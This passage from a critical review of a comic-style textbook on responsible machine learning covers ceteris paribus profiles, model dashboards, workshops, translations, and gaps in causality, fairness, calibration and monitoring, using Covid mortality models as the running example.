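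Norsk Regnesentral, a Norwegian research institute, publishes an R package called shapr that takes such correlations into account, and describes the results as more accurate. Dorador also warns that Shapley methods often assume independent variables and can be unreliable when the variables aren't independent. But allowing for correlation brings back the problem with Kozak's version, because a variable the model never uses can receive a share of the prediction. Overwriting is better for the book's purpose of finding out what a model has learned, as long as the reader remembers that some of the cases it creates could not exist.

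### Step 9: changing one fact about Steve

Break-down plots and Shapley values divide up Steve's prediction. A ceteris paribus profile ("other things being equal") shows what the prediction would be if one fact about him were different. For age, the reader changes Steve's age to t, leaves everything else as it is and plots the model's output for each t. Averaging these profiles over everyone in the data gives the partial dependence curve from step 7.

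*Step 9. Ceteris Paribus* also uses the profiles to measure variable importance. The more Steve's profile for a variable moves away from his actual prediction, the higher that variable's "oscillation" score. The table lists these scores next to the permutation importance of the same variables in the same forest.

| Variable | Rise in loss after shuffling, summer data | Oscillation score for Steve |
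|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.158 | 0.229 |
| Cardiovascular disease | 0.021 | 0.040 |
| Diabetes | 0.008 | 0.051 |
| Cancer | 0.006 | 0.096 |
| Kidney disease | 0.005 | 0.164 |
| Gender | 0.003 | 0.033 |
| Neurological disease | 0.001 | 0.032 |

Kidney disease rises from fifth place to second, and cardiovascular disease drops from second to fifth, partly because kidney disease is much rarer. Only 1.7% of the spring patients had it, and at that rate shuffling the column changes about 3% of the records, which can hardly affect the AUC. Shuffling cardiovascular disease changes about 20%. Kidney disease is still dangerous for those who have it, since 62 of the 173 spring patients with it died. If Steve had it too, the forest would give him a very different score.

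The two columns differ in what they measure, as well as in whether the explanation is global or local. Permutation importance measures lost performance, which requires the true outcomes, while oscillation measures changes in the prediction without using the outcomes. For a fairer comparison, readers could average the absolute Shapley values of everyone in the data, a method Biecek describes in the tutorial, and compare the result with Steve's own values.

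Even two local methods can give different results for Steve. Like almost everyone else in the data, he doesn't have kidney disease. Setting the variable to "no" for everyone would change at most 1.7% of the records at the spring rate, and no prediction can change by more than 1. Kidney disease therefore contributes at most 0.017 to his break-down plot, whatever the order of the variables, while its oscillation score is 0.164. It explains almost none of Steve's current risk, but developing it would change that risk considerably. A doctor who confused the two results might attribute his current score to kidney disease, which he doesn't have.

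The age score needs particular caution. The ages start at 0, so the score uses the forest's prediction for a newborn boy with cardiovascular disease. Forests also tend to produce jagged profiles, in which the risk has narrow peaks or falls for a few years and then rises again. According to *Step 9*, these irregularities are artefacts and a sign of instability.

The four models differ most for the oldest patients. The CDC model's predicted risk jumps at age 85, while the others' rises quickly from 60 and soon reaches very high values. The profiles show only the models' predictions, so readers have to compare these with the recorded deaths to judge which model is right.

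Biecek, Kozak and Zawada end the analysis by concluding that risk rises with age along a curve closer to exponential than linear, and they leave readers to build new models from this. The workshop's logistic regression already has this pattern, since its odds of death rise by about 9% per year of age, doubling roughly every eight years.

### Step 10: releasing the model

In the R edition, deployment is the phase when the final model reaches its users. *Step 10. Model Deployment* covers it with two dashboards, so readers do not have to write a separate command for every plot.

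The R package modelStudio turns an explainer into a web page on which the user chooses what each panel shows. It calculates the explanations in advance, so the page can take a long time to generate but then responds quickly. The page needs no server, and people can save it or email it. Arena is better suited to comparing several models. The reader adds the four Covid models and a few people such as Steve, then either calculates everything beforehand or runs a server that produces explanations on request. The server is more convenient with many models or a large data set.

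The design follows a 2020 paper by Hubert Baniecki and Biecek, *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis*. In his tutorial slides on this work, Biecek states that several complementary explanations are more effective than one, but the slides include no results from users. Steve's case makes the idea plausible, since a break-down plot alone would not show how much kidney disease could change his risk. But more panels also give people more chances to mix up what the different methods show.

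The dashboards are tools for examining models. A developer would learn a lot from seeing Steve's risk as 0.084 in one model and 0.344 in another, but a public calculator such as crs19.pl would need to give Steve one figure, and someone would have to check that it was about right. The chapter says little about how to choose that figure or how to look after a model once people are using it. It recommends the dashboards because analysts often lack the time for a detailed analysis. The dashboards save time on drawing plots, but someone who knows the disease still has to interpret the plots.

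## Teaching with the book and what a teacher has to add

### Readers and workshops

Biecek and colleagues wrote in their 2021 announcement that the book would require no prior knowledge of machine learning and would suit both high-school students and experienced analysts. On the book's endorsements page, Łukasz Rajkowski, an editor of the Polish popular science monthly *Delta*, agrees, asking only for an open mind and solid high-school mathematics.

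The group expects more from workshop participants. In 2022 MI2DataLab assumed that they knew R and had basic knowledge of predictive models, and in 2023 Biecek assumed the same with Python in place of R. A reader who can't program can still enjoy the comic and follow the intuitions, but can't change one of Bit's decisions and see what happens, which is what Biecek most wants readers to do. Beginners may also get stuck on the mistakes in the R code for steps 3 and 7 and blame themselves, so a teacher should run all the code before the class does.

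The group taught the material at useR!, the annual conference of R users, before the book was out. In 2021, Biecek, Kozak, Hubert Baniecki and Jakub Wiśniewski led participants through the whole story in three hours. The 2022 and 2023 workshops were planned as one third lecture, one third code that the tutor explains, and one third exercises. Both timetables have 170 minutes of teaching, but the 2022 workshop split its exercises into five ten-minute slots, while the 2023 tutorial had two half-hour slots. The later timetable looks better for beginners, because ten minutes is very little time for someone who first has to fix an error.

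In 2022 participants chose one of four data sets for the exercises. MI2DataLab recommended the Covid data for beginners, who could copy the examples unchanged, and a large data set on football players' market value for advanced users. In 2023 everyone had the same two exercises, which were to reproduce the Covid results and then apply the same methods to data on the passengers of the *Titanic*. The *Titanic* exercise is more useful for a teacher, because a student can rerun the Covid code without understanding it.

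These workshops are the best-documented uses of the book. Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues recommend it as complementary reading for machine learning courses, but public syllabuses that assign it are hard to find.

Volunteers and members of the group have translated the book into five languages. The Beta and Bit site lists the languages and their translators. *How many languages do we need to learn about responsible machine learning* (Kozak, 2022) discusses the translations in connection with useR! 2022.

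| Language | Translators | Title in English |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Juan C. Correa, Yanina Bellini Saibene | The Traveller's Guide to Responsible Machine Learning |
| German | Gero Szepannek | Hitchhiking through the Galaxy of Responsible Machine Learning |
| Turkish | Mustafa Çavuş, Özlem Kurt Çavuş | Guide to Responsible Machine Learning |
| Polish | Anna Kozak, Aleksander Zawada, Hubert Baniecki, Przemysław Biecek | Introduction to Predictive Modelling |
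| Vietnamese | Lý Hoàng Thiên | 4.0.1 Building a Machine Learning Model Together with Beta and Bit |

The Polish and Vietnamese titles leave out the word "responsible" and describe the contents rather well.

### The published review

Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues reviewed the book in the *Journal of Statistical Theory and Applications* in September 2022. They summarise its message as a sequence: prepare the data, understand it, propose several models, audit them carefully and only then deploy them. They consider the book a good starting point for beginners and refer more expert readers to longer works.

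The reviewers had ties to the book. Fernando Marmolejo-Ramos, the review's lead author, also wrote an endorsement for the book, recommending it to "anyone daring to tickle the power of machine learning". A co-author, Juan C. Correa of the CESA business school in Bogotá, is probably the person of the same name who worked on the Spanish translation. SmarterPoland.pl published that translation, *La Guía del Viajero al Aprendizaje Automático Responsable*, in May 2022, four months before the review. The book's imprint also lists Rajkowski as the book's reviewer. These ties don't make the praise insincere, but they do mean it isn't independent. The review is most useful for what it adds on inductive inference, causality and interpretability.

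Inductive inference means reasoning from the cases in the data to cases outside them. Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues think the book pays too little attention to verifying hypotheses and to the limits of extrapolation. The book tests one extrapolation, from spring to summer 2020. But ordering a vaccination queue requires extrapolating further, from recorded cases to people months later, most of whom haven't been infected.

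Under interpretability, the reviewers point out that the book covers only data in tables and leaves out the uncertainty of each prediction. They suggest conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible outcomes and includes the true one at a rate the user chooses, say 95% of the time. A teacher who tries this on the Covid data will find that predicting that everyone survives already meets the 95% target without identifying anyone at risk. The class would have to require 95% separately for those who died and those who survived. The method's guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the ones used to set it up, but the death rate halved between spring and summer.

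### "What if" and what a treatment would do

Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues note that the book presents its models without implying causation. They accept this as a teaching decision but warn that readers can't ignore causation. The explanation methods make it hard to ignore, because *Step 9. Ceteris Paribus* introduces its profiles as a way to answer "what if" questions, and a patient who asks "what if I didn't have heart disease?" is usually asking about treatment.

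The logistic regression from the 2022 workshop is a good example because its coefficients are public. It gives a 73-year-old man with none of the listed illnesses a 13.5% risk of death. Cardiovascular disease multiplies the odds by 2.17, so the same man with the disease has a risk of 25.3%. His profile for cardiovascular disease therefore drops by almost 12 percentage points when the reader changes "yes" to "no".

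Treating the man would not have that effect. The column records whether he has the disease, and a patient whose blood pressure is under control still has a "yes". The data contain nothing about treatment, so no profile can show its effect. People with cardiovascular disease may also smoke more or be frailer than others their age. The data have no columns for smoking or frailty, so the model would attribute part of that extra risk to the disease.

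Two reasonable analyses can give very different answers about diabetes. In the spring data, the odds of death were 6.4 times as high for people with diabetes as for everyone else. In the logistic regression, which holds age, gender and the other illnesses constant, the ratio is only 1.14, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.58. Much of the raw difference arises because people with diabetes tend to be older and have other illnesses. But diabetes can damage the heart and kidneys, so holding those illnesses constant also removes some of the harm it does from the estimate. So 6.4 is probably too high an estimate of the effect of diabetes, and 1.14 may be too low. To choose between them, or to settle on a value in between, students need assumptions about what causes what, which a better AUC doesn't provide.

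The vaccination problem also raises a causal question. A queue should start with the people whom a vaccine would help most, but the models rank people by their risk without one. Suppose one person has a 10% risk of dying if infected, which the vaccine would halve, and another has an 8% risk, which it would cut by 90%. Vaccination lowers the first person's risk by 5 points and the second person's by 7.2, yet the model ranks the first person higher. Age affects risk so much that this may seldom matter when comparing a 40-year-old with an 80-year-old, but it could matter among 80-year-olds.

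### Fairness

In the 2023 tutorial, the word "fair" mostly describes how Shapley values divide a payout. Fairness between groups of people comes up only on the closing slide, where Biecek lists it among the values a model could be checked against. The book's other steps have no exercise on group fairness.

The software is available, since Baniecki, Kretowicz and colleagues (2021), in *dalex*, present the Python package as a tool for fairness as well as explanation. Checks of group fairness usually compare a few rates between two groups:

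- the share of people the model flags (statistical parity)
- recall (equal opportunity)
- the false positive rate (predictive equality)
- precision (predictive parity)

Gender is the obvious variable for a class to try. In the spring data, 5.6% of the men died (271 of 4,825) and 4.7% of the women (242 of 5,175). Students should first set the cutoff to 0.1, because at DALEX's default the tuned forest in R predicts too few of the deaths to compare recall between men and women. Even at 0.1, the small number of deaths limits the comparison. If men made up the same share of deaths in summer as in spring, the summer deaths would include about 123 men and 110 women. With recall near 90%, a difference of up to 8 percentage points could then easily be chance.

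Students are likely to find the discussion afterwards harder than the code. The logistic regression gives the healthy 73-year-old man a risk of 13.5% and a woman of the same age and health 7.3%. The CDC model gives both 3.3% because it doesn't use gender. The class can then discuss whether it is fair to vaccinate the man first. Students who think fairness means ignoring gender will prefer the CDC model, and those who think it means protecting people according to their risk will prefer the regression. Both groups can use dalex to see how their choice affects the rates, but they have to argue about the choice themselves.

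Gender is also an easy case because the data include it. Nobody can run the same check for miners or for people who had trouble getting a test.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match what happens, so that about 10 in every 100 people with a score of 0.10 die. The AUC doesn't measure calibration, but people who use a calculator like the one in *Step 10. Model Deployment* depend on it.

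The printed results allow only one check of the CDC model, at age 85 and over, and the model passes it. The models trained on the spring data do much worse. MI2DataLab printed the distribution of each workshop model's errors on the summer data, from which a class can calculate a lower bound on the number of deaths each model predicted. The expected number of deaths in a group is the sum of its members' scores. The table covers the people each model scored below 0.1, who are most of the population and probably most of a calculator's users.

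| Workshop model | People scored below 0.1 | Deaths predicted, at least | Deaths recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 8,653 | 61 | 32 |
| Forest | 8,633 | 76 | 23 |
| Logistic regression | 8,935 | 88 | 36 |

The forest predicted more than three times as many deaths in this group as occurred. It has the highest AUC of the three models but the worst calibration on this check. A student who had read only the book's performance tables would have no reason to suspect the poor calibration.

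A simple fix is to multiply everyone's odds by one factor, chosen so that the predicted total equals the recorded total. This leaves the ranking and the AUC unchanged. The class should choose the factor on one half of the summer data and test it on the other half, since a factor chosen on all the data would make the totals match whether or not it works on new data.

The workshop output also includes the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for a death, 0 for a survival). Lower is better, and both the forest and the logistic regression score 0.037 on the spring data. To interpret this score, students need to compare it with that of a model that gives everyone the average risk, which scores 0.049 in spring. The same kind of constant prediction scores 0.023 in summer, when fewer people died. A model's Brier score could therefore fall from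 spring to summer because there were fewer deaths, even if the model isn't good.

Students may also damage the calibration themselves by balancing the data. Only 5% of the spring patients died, and people with such data are often advised to copy the rare cases until both outcomes are equally frequent. In *The McMaster Health Information Research Unit*, health researchers report that doing this made their model highly accurate but poorly calibrated, while the model trained on the original data was well calibrated. In the Covid data, balancing would multiply the odds of death by about 18.5, which would turn a true risk of 1% into a predicted risk of about 16%.

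### Monitoring after release

Biecek's definition of responsible machine learning ends with monitoring, but neither the tutorial nor step 10 teaches it. Baniecki and colleagues treat it as part of good practice, because a model's performance can decline as the data change.

The Covid files contain no dates, so a class can only simulate monitoring. Students can, for example, split the summer file into ten batches of 1,000 people and treat the batches as arriving one after another. Each batch will have about 23 deaths, compared with 51, give or take about 7, at the spring rate, so the fall in the death rate should be visible in the first batch. Students can then compare the recorded deaths with the sum of the model's scores to see whether the model predicted the fall because the new patients were younger or healthier.

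A decline in ranking is much harder to notice. With 23 deaths, an AUC of 0.945 has a standard error of about 0.033, nearly as large as the difference in AUC between the CDC model and the tuned forest. A team that watched only the AUC would either get many false alarms or have to wait months for enough deaths to detect a decline.

Using the model also changes the outcomes being monitored. If a health service vaccinates the people with the highest scores, fewer of them will die, and the model will seem to have overestimated their risk. Its scores estimate the risk for unvaccinated people in 2020, and none of its seven variables records vaccination. Someone then has to decide whether to retrain the model, add a vaccination variable or take the calculator offline.

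### The authors' reply, and what readers learn

Biecek answers complaints about missing material by saying that the comic is short. In *Backstage* he writes that it had no room for some models that had given promising results, and he leaves the mathematics to *Explanatory Model Analysis*. That is a fair reason to omit formulas, since a reader who wants the derivation of Shapley values knows what to look up. It is a weaker reason to omit calibration, because a beginner who finishes step 10 can't tell that the risk on the screen might be three times too high, and so has no reason to open a second book. One extra page with the table above would have been enough to warn them.

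Biecek himself raises the question of whether the comic helps people learn, writing that one can always ask how much education there is in "edutainment". He describes what participants did at the 2021 workshop but gives no test results, and Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues judge the book as expert readers. The wider field has similar gaps. Alvarez's 2025 doctoral dissertation in computer science, *Safety, AI Ethics, and Education*, concludes that more research is needed on how best to teach future practitioners about the ethical difficulties of AI.

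Studies of comics in other subjects could only partly fill the gap, because Biecek's case for this comic rests on the characters' arguments about decisions. A teacher with enough students could test whether those arguments help. Half the students, chosen at random, would get the book as it is, and the rest would get the same text and code with the characters' decisions retold in plain prose. Everyone would then receive a new model with a planted fault, such as a column whose values would not be known when the prediction is made. The teacher would count how many students in each group found the fault and score how well they explained it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation in those scores, the study would need about 64 students per group. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 175 per group, more than most single courses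 can provide, so several of the translators might have to run the study together.
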